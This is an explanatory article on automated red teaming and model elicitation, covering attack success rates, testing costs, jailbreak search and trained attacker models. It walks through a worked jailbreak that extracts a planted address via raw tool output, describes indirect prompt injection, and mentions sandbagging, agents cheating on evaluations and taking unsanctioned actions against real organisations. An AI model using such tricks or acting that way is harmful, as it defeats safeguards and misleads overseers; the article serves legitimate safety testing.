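# Automating red teaming and model elicitation

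## What red teaming and elicitation are

In artificial intelligence, red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model behaves harmfully or its safeguards fail. Model elicitation is technical work to get a model to show the full extent of its capabilities or tendencies. AI companies do both before they release a model, and so do government institutes and outside researchers. Red teamers try to find out whether a failure exists, while people doing elicitation try to find out how capable the model is, such as how difficult a computer break-in it could manage if somebody competent set it up for the job.

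The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition doesn't specify who does the testing, and OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) allows for both people and AI. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines elicitation as work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities and propensities, so that testers can measure the full range that is likely within reach. Enhancement matters for measurement because a language model's performance depends heavily on how someone sets it up, so a tester who takes the first answer measures the set-up as much as the model. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to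 show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission notes that the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

### A red-teaming exercise

Suppose a phone company's customer-service chat runs on a language model that can look up account records but is instructed to discuss only the signed-in customer's account. A tester wants to know whether it will leak another customer's record. She adds ten invented customers with invented home addresses to the database, so that no real person's data is at risk. She signs in as an ordinary customer and asks for the address of one of the invented customers. The model refuses. She claims to be that customer's sister with a parcel to deliver, and it refuses again. On the third try, she asks the model to test its lookup tool on that customer's number and paste the raw output, and the address appears.

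The phone company's model is the *target model*, the model under test. Each message or whole conversation that the tester sends is a *test input*. The instruction about other people's accounts is a *safeguard*. Safeguards also include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access.

The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. In the phone example, a one-line rule is enough because it only has to search the reply for the planted address. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The paper distinguishes the judge from the criterion the tester cares about, which an expert reading the company's policy might apply. The two nearly coincide in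 the phone example, but they differ more when the question is whether a reply was hateful or whether a chemistry answer would be of any use to a poisoner.

A *threat model* is a stated account of who might cause which harm, by what means and in what setting. The tester above is imagining someone like a stalker with an ordinary account, no technical skill and one evening to try. If she had imagined a gang with a stolen employee login, she would have run different tests. Chouldechova and colleagues formally define a threat model by three components: the criterion for success, a probability distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, such as their resources and what they know about the target.

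The result is usually reported as an *attack success rate*, which can be calculated in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the tester makes 20 attempts on each of the ten planted records, 200 in all, and 12 attempts succeed, spread over six of the records. The rate is 6% as a share of attempts, but 60% as a share of goals, counting a record as leaked if any attempt on it worked. Both figures are correct, but the 6% describes an attacker who tries once and the 60% describes one who tries 20 times.

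The gap between the two widens quickly with the number of attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Chouldechova and colleagues use this to critique a published comparison of two ways to get past a model's refusals. One method, which varies the settings used to generate the model's replies, scored 89%, and the other, which appends a machine-generated string to the request, scored 31%. But the first score came from sampling 392 replies to each request and keeping the most promising, while the second came from sampling only one. With 392 samples, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

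They also tried a crude attack, sending the same harmful requests unaltered 50 times each, with the randomness of the model's replies turned up. This succeeded for 83% of the requests on the chat version of Llama 2 7B. An earlier study of the same requests reported 31% for single tries and 88% for the best of its 17 specialised attack methods, but it used a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable. An attack success rate is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the number of tries.

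### An elicitation exercise

Suppose a tester gives a coding model a hundred programming tasks, each with automatic checks on the finished program. (The numbers here are invented.) With one answer per task and no help, the model solves 30. The tester then builds a *scaffold*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for multi-step tasks. This scaffold lets the model run its code, read the error messages and revise up to ten times, and the model now solves 55. When the tester has it write five solutions to each task and submit the most promising, it solves 62, still without any retraining.

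These are standard techniques. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists them in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, along with prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts and set-ups where several copies of a model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques, which users can apply after a model's release, improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI models can do, cites work by the evaluation organisation METR in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain multi-step tasks.

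The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a tester drew out of a model and what a capable, motivated user could draw out. If a skilled outsider later spends a month on the coding model and gets it to solve 70 of the tasks, the gap was 40 tasks after the tester's first attempt and 8 after her last. She can't calculate the gap when she writes her report, because she doesn't yet have the outsider's result.

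The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with this by tying the effort to a threat model. Developers who sign it must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario being tested, and must test with scaffolds and tools like those the model will be used with. A threat model also limits how much testers have to try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, suggests in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that testers imagine, for example, somebody who has stolen a model but lacks the data and computing power to retrain it much, rather than an enemy with unlimited resources.

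Red teaming and elicitation share many techniques, and the same team may do both, but they treat refusals differently. To someone red teaming the phone company's chat, a refusal means that the safeguard held, but it gets in the way of measuring capability because the model may be able to do what it declined to do. The Code accordingly lists refusals, along with software bugs, among the things that can artificially lower a capability estimate, and calls for developers to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy also separates the two kinds of evaluation, with testers usually measuring maximum capability before the developer adds safeguards and testing the safeguards afterwards.

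### What a result can prove

A single reply containing the planted address shows that the model can leak it, provided the judge was right. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of red teaming as a kind of "existence proof". A search that finds no leak proves far less. If the model leaks in one conversation out of a thousand, a tester who holds a thousand independent conversations still has about a 37% chance of seeing no leak. That figure assumes she tried the right sort of conversation. If the model leaks only when asked for raw tool output and she never asks for it, no number of other questions will reveal the leak.

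Elicitation also gives only a lower bound. A model that solves 62 of 100 tasks can solve at least those 62, unless it saw the answers in training, and it might be able to solve some of the other 38. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on the evaluation, in which case even a diligent tester will underestimate it.

This creates a mismatch between what people want from a capability evaluation and what they get. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the scores that particular models will achieve. A company needs that upper bound to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI for cyberattack, argues that a developer's evaluation gives a lower bound instead. The two positions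 are closer than they sound, because both make the upper bound depend on assumptions about how well the elicitation worked, which Redwood Research calls "a messy empirical question". Without strong evidence on that question, it seems right to treat the result as a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish their figures as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them, so that others know what remains untested.

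The value of a clean result therefore depends on the amount and quality of testing behind it. Finding no way to make a model do something is stronger evidence after six months of work by specialists than after an afternoon of testing.

### Benchmarks and uplift studies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring, which lets people compare models with one another and over time. The hundred programming tasks above could be one. Elicitation is then what the tester does to the model before and during the benchmark. Red teaming differs more from a benchmark, because a red teamer chooses each new test based on the model's last reply instead of using a fixed set. The successful attacks from one exercise can become a benchmark for the next model, and OpenAI describes reusing its red-teaming data in this way.

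A human uplift study tests whether people do better at a task with a model's help. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, one group has a model, a control group has only web search, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol for making a pathogen. The difference in their performance is the uplift. Red teaming rarely includes such a comparison. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a framework for measuring uplift, criticizes red-teaming exercises for stopping as soon as harmful content appears, without asking whether anyone could use it or could have found it elsewhere. This criticism is strong for weapons, where alarming output may add nothing to what is already in a textbook, but much weaker for the phone company, where the leaked address is itself the harm.

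*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a later report from the same industry body, ranks the methods by effort. It describes automated evaluations, such as knowledge benchmarks, as relatively quick to run. Expert red teaming and uplift studies need skilled people and more time, but they can examine complex scenarios in more depth.

### Degrees of automation

A tester writes tests, runs them, judges the responses and chooses what to test next, and a program can take over any of these jobs. *Automated red teaming* is red teaming in which a program, usually another language model, generates the tests, judges the results, or both. The table gives four degrees of automation, which real projects mix.

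| Degree of automation | What the program does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | Passes messages to the target model and stores the replies | Choose the risks, write every test, judge every response, decide what to try next |
| Automated running and judging | Sends prepared tests in bulk and scores the responses | Write the tests, check a sample of the judge's decisions, plan the next round |
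| Automated generation as well | Also writes new tests for goals that people supply | Supply the goals, review the successful attacks, plan the next round |
| Fully automated loop | Also chooses what to test next from earlier results | Set the threat model and the criteria for success, write the instructions, set the budget, check the findings, decide what to fix or release |

Public competitions sit near the top of the table. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, worked with AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers to analyse a competition in which large numbers of people attacked real models. CAISI favours such events because real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to the defence they face. A method that OpenAI described in 2024 sits near the bottom. One model generates examples of advice that ChatGPT should not give, such as how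 to steal a car. A second model is trained to trick ChatGPT into giving that advice, and is rewarded both for succeeding and for differing from its past attempts. People at OpenAI still decide which areas to test, and whether an odd reply breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one.

Researchers have moved a long way down the table. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and classed 190 of them as automated and 38 as manual. (This is a count of publications. It doesn't show how companies divide their testing.)

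They then ran an experiment that bears on the last column of the table. They kept the attacking model, its method and the judge fixed, and varied only the instructions, which they adapted from five real exercises with human testers. They tested 45 versions, running 100 attacks with each version on each of five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Instructions that named the risk very broadly or very precisely led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The main experiment used a single attack method, but the patterns held when they repeated the test with a frontier model as attacker and target. So even at the bottom of the table, whoever writes the instructions determines much of what the program will find.

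Thorough testing is expensive, and automation could provide more of it for the same money. Governments have begun to include such testing in their rules, but people disagree about whether those rules should reward hours of skilled work, the use of automation, or a demonstrated result. An early draft of the EU's Code had targets in engineering hours.

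## Why thorough testing takes so much work

The tester at the phone company needed only three messages to find a leak. Showing that the chat never leaks, or does so very rarely, would take her far longer, because she would have to try many kinds of conversation, and enough of each to catch rare failures. Testing for dangerous capabilities would also require experts, a lot of computing power and sometimes a laboratory. She would have to repeat much of the work whenever the model changed.

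### The number of combinations

Suppose a company wants to test a general-purpose assistant for 10 risks in 20 languages. Users can type, speak or send images. The assistant can have any of 5 sets of tools, and conversations can be short, medium or long. The company runs 4 versions of the model, each with a standard and a strict safeguard setting. Multiplying these gives

$$10 \times 20 \times 3 \times 5 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 = 72{,}000$$

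combinations. At 20 conversations an hour, holding a single conversation for each would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A sixth set of tools would add another 14,400 combinations.

These invented numbers are probably too low. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, refer to hundreds of categories of harm and thousands of languages, and say safety training is weakest in the languages with the least data.

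Testers don't try every combination. They can use a threat model to rule many out, and they can skip some cases that resemble ones they have already tested, but a safeguard that holds in one case often fails in similar ones. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes systems that refuse some malicious requests and answer others outright, even within one category of misuse.

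Safeguard settings can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes a configuration for approved cyber defenders. With this configuration, Astra completed 92% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a software exploit, compared with 2.4% without it. Someone who tested only one configuration would have badly misjudged the other. OpenAI also ran separate tests for requests with images, agents using tools, users under 18, and a stricter refusal setting for high-risk accounts.

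### Rare failures

Some failures happen so seldom that even a large number of tests can miss them. Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of conversations, and a tester draws $n$ conversations at random from the ones users actually have. If the conversations are independent, the chance that she sees no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence, she sets this chance to 5%:

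$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

To show that a failure happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, the tester therefore needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. At 20 an hour, that takes 15,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. A failure that frequent would occur about 100 times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations. If the tester sees one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and she needs about 470,000 conversations to support the same claim.

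Testers also have to judge the replies. If they use a program that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, it will raise about 300 false alarms in 300,000 conversations. If the model fails once in 100,000 conversations, there will also be about three real failures, and a person will have to read all the flagged replies to find them.

The calculation assumes random, independent tests, which red teamers rarely have because they adapt each test to the last reply. A company with real traffic can get closer. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate its harassment policy. (Researchers are also working on ways to forecast rare failures from smaller samples, which rest on further assumptions.)

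A directed search finds failures much sooner because the tester looks where she expects them, but she can no longer use the share of her tests that fail to estimate how often users will encounter a failure. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, and about 5% of its replies broke the policy on sexual content. In the simulation of ordinary use, the estimate was 0.07%.

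A low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't protect against an attacker, who looks for requests that are likely to cause failures. If a particular request for raw tool output always exposes a customer's address, a stalker can send it even though ordinary customers almost never do. A company needs to test both ordinary use and deliberate attacks, because neither kind of testing can replace the other.

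### Experts and other testers

Early large-scale red teaming relied on large numbers of people to write attacks. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, with a dataset of 38,961 attacks by human testers. Crowdworkers can tell when a reply is abusive, but far fewer people can tell whether instructions for growing a virus would work.

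OpenAI warned in 2024 that people would need more and more knowledge to judge the output of more capable models. AISI's results suggest that this has already happened in parts of biology. Human experts scored 44% on its questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, and the best models scored almost 1.9 times that. An expert who would get most of the questions wrong would probably struggle to spot the errors in a better answer. In cyber security, AISI's hardest tasks typically require more than ten years of experience.

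Before anyone runs a test, experts also have to decide what to test. While preparing for models with more dangerous biological capabilities than Astra's, OpenAI brought together 25 specialists, including virologists and synthetic biologists, for two days, or about 50 expert-days of work. They helped the company work out which steps towards a biological weapon a model might make easier, and which evaluations could detect this.

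Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a workshop proposal by Zhang and colleagues, notes that some testers look for security bugs while others spend their time provoking racist or sexist output. Earlier research found that repeated exposure to such content causes psychological harm to crowdworkers and content moderators. Zhang and colleagues add that testers differ in skill and resilience, which affects how well they cope with the pressure.

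Most of the evidence on the psychological effects of red teaming comes from related jobs. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on red teamers themselves, although it cites one study in which they faced psychological challenges similar to those of moderators and data labellers. Red teaming may be worse in one respect, because testers have to play the abuser and keep the conversation going, while moderators look at what somebody else wrote. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) therefore recommends "de-roling", in which testers step out of the part after a session, along with more secure employment.

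Other protections include content warnings, breaks, checks on testers' mood and the right to refuse a topic. Each costs money or reduces the hours available for testing, and the right to refuse probably reduces them most for the most disturbing topics. Volunteers and crowdworkers get only the protections that organisers choose to offer.

### Long runs and repeated trials

Elicitation takes a different kind of skilled labour. AISI spent two weeks experimenting with ways to improve the scaffold around one leading model, changing its instructions, its command-line tool and the way it handled long tasks. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI has described elicitation as "part science, part craft" and says its methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so this work may have to be repeated for the next model.

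Agents then need long runs to show what they can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes.) Attempts cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. Running a hundred tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000 at the average price, and comparing five scaffolds this way would cost about $50,000.

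A smaller token budget would save money but give the wrong answer for some tasks. About 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so each further gain of that size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the previous one.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, links an agent's token budget to the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. At the top price in the March study, a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, so ten attempts at each of 20 tasks of that size would cost about $240,000. These are rough figures from cyber and software tasks, and token prices change. More compute also doesn't help on every task.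 On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

After the test runs finish, someone has to work out what happened in them. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post about AISI's work, explains why a pass rate isn't enough. Two models can solve the same number of tasks while one is more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. A failure may come from a bug in the test software, and a success may come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Set-up errors can also go unnoticed until after the results are published. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

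Testing capable agents also requires secure facilities. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environment and says more work remains.

### Short deadlines and repeated tests

Testers have to fit this work into the weeks between a model's completion and its release. Four outside companies had 36 days to test GPT-5.6's safeguards, from June 3, 2026, until OpenAI released the model on July 9. OpenAI describes this work as part of its most intensive safeguard testing up to then. It kept changing the safeguards in response to the companies' findings, so by the fifth week the system was no longer the one they had tested in the first.

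Astra followed eight weeks later. OpenAI re-ran jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier testing, tried systematic variations of them, and searched for new kinds. The old attacks and their variations produced no successful exploits on its benchmark, but the new search found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then had to address. It added two more models to Astra's system card on September 22 and an always-on agent product on September 29. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes manual red teaming as expensive, hard to reproduce and difficult to scale across model versions. A release schedule like this one makes all three problems worse.

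### How the effort to find a flaw has changed

AISI has published some of the few figures on how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. It measures how long they take to find a *universal jailbreak*, which works across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. In tests of safeguards against biological misuse, this time rose from 10 minutes on one system to more than 7 hours on another released six months later. An expert broke the first system with a publicly known technique, but the second required a new one.

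This comparison covers only two systems, so it doesn't establish a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's results, Davies (2025) gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. It found almost no relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack.

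Better safeguards make testing take more work. An afternoon without success is fairly good evidence that something has improved if an expert could previously break the system in 10 minutes, but weak evidence if a break already took 7 hours.

Later results are mixed. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours, though it could see information about the safeguards that a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming companies tested Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to get past its policies and leave the model's abilities intact.

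Companies now also report how much computing their testing uses. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A thousand A100s would need about a month. With the best jailbreak from this search, GPT-5.6 initially solved 10% of a set of cyber tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI reported 200,000 GPU hours for Astra, but that figure covers only one part of the search and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says that its newer attackers achieve more with the same computing power, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it tested Astra less.

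### Which costs automation lowers

A program that can hold thousands of conversations at once nearly solves the problem of cost for some of the work, but not all of it, because scale is not the only source of cost. Suppose a tester earns $50 an hour and a program can hold a conversation for five cents. The 300,000 conversations in the earlier calculation would then cost $750,000 with the tester and $15,000 with the program. Programs can also translate an attack into 20 languages, vary its wording and re-run old attacks on a new version of the model overnight.

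Preparation may also come to take less work. Dheekonda and two colleagues describe an agent that takes a goal in plain language, chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of altering a prompt, then runs the tests and writes them up. They claim that this reduces weeks of work to hours. All three work for Dreadnode, the company whose software the agent uses. Their case study tests Llama Scout, an open-weight model from 2025, so it is weak evidence of how long it would take to test a well-defended system. A person also still has to choose what the agent probes.

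For elicitation, automation saves labour but not necessarily money, because long runs still use computing power. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends testing on a task once the estimate is precise enough, which avoids some unnecessary repeats. Automation should also spare testers from writing abusive messages, although anyone who reviews successful attacks still has to read the replies.

Running more tests automatically doesn't reduce the work needed for threat modelling, expert judgement or physical trials. AISI used language models to score laboratory protocols that other models had written, but it had to try some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check whether the scores were valid. Uplift studies also need human participants. In one, AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with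 people who had only the internet.

The work that automation doesn't speed up limits the total time saved. For example, a project might take 1,000 hours, with 700 spent writing, running and scoring tests and 300 spent on threat modelling, expert review and laboratory work. If automation cut the 700 hours to 7, the project would still take 307 hours, about a third of the original time. The saving shrinks further if automated testing finds many more possible failures than people did, because experts then have more results to review.

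## How programs search for a model's failures

Automated red teaming runs a loop of four steps. A program proposes a test input, sends it to the target model, has a judge score the reply, and uses the score to choose the next input. The tester at the phone company did much the same by hand when she changed her story after each refusal, but a program can repeat the loop hundreds of thousands of times.

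Methods differ mainly in how they use the score. Some retrain the model that writes the tests, usually called the *attacker*. Others leave the attacker unchanged and collect good tests from which it can make new ones. Agents change their approach partway through a conversation. All of these methods need people to define what counts as a failure. A careless definition can ruin the search, because the program moves towards whatever the judge scores highly, even if that isn't what people meant.

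### One language model testing another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind described a version of the loop that many later attackers build on. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, the company's 280-billion-parameter model. Gopher also wrote the test questions. A much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, judged whether each reply was offensive.

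The researchers tried four ways of writing the questions. The simplest was to give Gopher the heading "List of questions to ask someone" and sample half a million different questions. Although the heading included no instruction to be provocative, 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, for a total of 18,444 failures.

They then tried *few-shot prompting*, which means putting examples in the prompt. They added five of the sampled questions to the list that Gopher continued, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of picking a question was proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $r$ was the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T = 0.1$. A question whose reply scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often than the sampled ones and were about as varied.

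With *supervised learning*, the researchers retrained Gopher to imitate the questions that had drawn offensive replies. Its new questions drew about as many offensive replies as those from few-shot prompting, but they were less varied.

*Reinforcement learning* adds a reward. The attacker writes a question, the judge gives the reply a score $r$, and training makes the attacker more likely to write questions that earn high rewards. The reward here was $-\log(1-r)$, which is about 0.1 when $r$ is 0.1, 2.3 when $r$ is 0.9 and 4.6 when $r$ is 0.99. The most successful version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate from plain sampling. However, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask repeatedly what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

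Once the researchers had a judge, they could usually find a suitable heading to test for a new behaviour with a few minutes of trial and error. With other headings and judges, they found the chatbot giving out real phone numbers as its own, repeating private text from its training data, and discussing some groups of people more offensively than others. They still had to decide which behaviours to look for and read through the failures to understand them.

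### Why an attacker repeats itself

The "invisible" questions were a predictable result of the reward. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward,

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,s(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes test $x$ and $s(x)$ is the reward that test earns on average. Suppose that the attacker has found three questions, which work 40%, 35% and 5% of the time, and that each success earns one point. If it asks all three equally often, it averages about 0.27 points. If it only asks the question that works 40% of the time, it averages 0.4. Training therefore pushes it towards that question, and the one that works 35% of the time drops out, even though it may expose a completely different failure.

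Adding a second question that works 40% of the time wouldn't help the attacker either, because it gets no extra reward for using both. A developer who fixed the one failure the attacker found would know very little about what else was wrong with the model.

Perez and colleagues had anticipated this problem and included a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the notation of later work, the attacker maximises

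$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right].$$

$R(y)$ measures how bad the target's reply $y$ is. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model it started as. Researchers choose the weight $\beta$, and if it is small, the attacker can end up repeating one trick. A large $\beta$ keeps the attacker close to an ordinary language model, which writes varied questions but is poor at finding failures.

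### Adding a reward for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried several values of $\beta$ and found none that gave both successful and varied tests. They borrowed a solution from research on exploration, in which a program learning a video game, for example, earns extra reward for reaching places it hasn't seen. Their attacker maximises

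$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

The term $-\log \pi(x)$ rewards randomness because it is large for tests that the attacker rarely writes. The terms $B_i(x)$ reward novelty by comparing each test with all the tests the attacker wrote earlier in training. One penalises shared sequences of words, and another similarity of meaning. The weights $\lambda$ set how much each term counts.

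The randomness term isn't enough on its own, because an attacker that picks at random among five old tricks is unpredictable but never tries anything new. The novelty terms reduce a trick's reward each time the attacker repeats it. Suppose a trick earns 0.9 for success and loses 0.1 for every near-identical test in the attacker's history. After five uses it earns only 0.4, so an untried trick worth 0.5 becomes the better choice.

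The attacker was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. In text continuation, the new reward made its tests more varied without making them less successful. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its tests were both more varied and more successful than those from earlier reinforcement-learning methods, probably because the attacker kept searching after finding its first few failures. Making the attacker's output more random also added variety, but much less. Rewarding variety in the *target's* replies didn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can earn that reward by repeating old tests.

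The researchers then tested the attacker on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had produced no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. They reported 196 prompts that drew toxic replies, but their published examples weaken that count. In one, Llama's reply was that becoming a doctor isn't realistic because the user is a language model. In another, it was that college football isn't a real activity. The judge gave the reply about doctors a 94% probability of being toxic. Both answers are bad, but hardly anyone would call them toxic. The 196 prompts are therefore better evidence that the search explored widely than that it found 196 safety failures.

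Somebody also has to choose the novelty weights, and the right values may depend on the model and task. If the weights are too high, the attacker earns most of its reward for writing strange tests that don't make the model fail.

### Separating the goal from the attack

OpenAI noted in 2024 that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that failed. To try to produce attacks that were both new and successful, it released a method that year in which one model generates goals and another learns to achieve them.

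*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which a language model first writes a long list of goals, or converts an existing collection of attacks into goals. Each goal comes with an instruction for the attacker and a yes-or-no question for the judge, such as whether a reply urges the user to exercise daily. This way, nobody has to build a separate judge for every goal. The model only has to make the goals varied, which is easy, because they don't need to work as attacks.

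The attacker then makes a series of attempts at each goal. It sees its earlier attempts and earns a reward

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{example}}$ keeps the first attempt close to an example that states the goal, and $R_{\text{diversity}}$ rewards later attempts for differing from earlier ones. $R_{\text{length}}$ discourages padding, which the attacker could otherwise use to make two attempts look different. Multiplying the terms stops the attacker from ignoring one of them. Scores of 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity have the same average as scores of 0.5 for both, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.

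Two attacks can also look different only because they concern different crimes. The researchers therefore represent each attack as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then subtract the part that the goals account for. The remainder mostly reflects style, and the diversity reward uses it to compare attacks.

They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 and tested them against GPT-4 Turbo. Each attacker made ten attempts at each of 654 goals it hadn't seen in training. The success rates below are the share of attempts that OpenAI's moderation model judged successful. Higher style scores mean more variety.

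| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| With a curiosity reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| With generated goals, one attempt at a time | 89% | 0.31 |
| With generated goals and a series of attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, with diversity measured by style | 79% | 0.48 |

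The last attacker's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of the attacker trained only to succeed, but its variety score was nearly ten times as high. This seems like a good trade for a developer who wants to know about many different weaknesses. But the figures are averages of three training runs, and results varied a lot between runs, most of all with the curiosity reward.

The attackers also usually failed to achieve their assigned goals. When an attempt counted as successful only if it achieved its goal, the success rate fell to 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on a series. Half of the success reward came from the moderation model and half from the question about the goal. The attackers mostly earned only the first half, producing plenty of prohibited content but rarely the kind assigned.

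This problem didn't arise in a second experiment, where the question about the goal was the only measure of success. The experiment tested *indirect prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads while working for a user. No general-purpose judge can detect such an attack, because a link that is harmless in one answer may be the result of an attack in another. An untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, while the trained attackers succeeded in 32% to 42%.

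### Training an attacker for new goals

These methods date from 2022 to 2024, and developers have since replaced the models researchers tested with them. More recently, researchers have aimed to train one attacker that can pursue any goal a tester describes, including goals that were not in its training data. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) tried this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted to cover goals such as getting a model to write malware or leak data, which ordinary content-safety judges often miss.

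The goals came from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses. For each goal, a large model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request and a scoring rubric. Combining these gave 36,220 training instructions. The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter version of the open-weight model Qwen3, wrote an attack for each instruction, and a judge applied the rubric to the target's reply. A successful attack scored 1, a failed attack scored 0, and output from which the program couldn't extract an attack scored −0.2.

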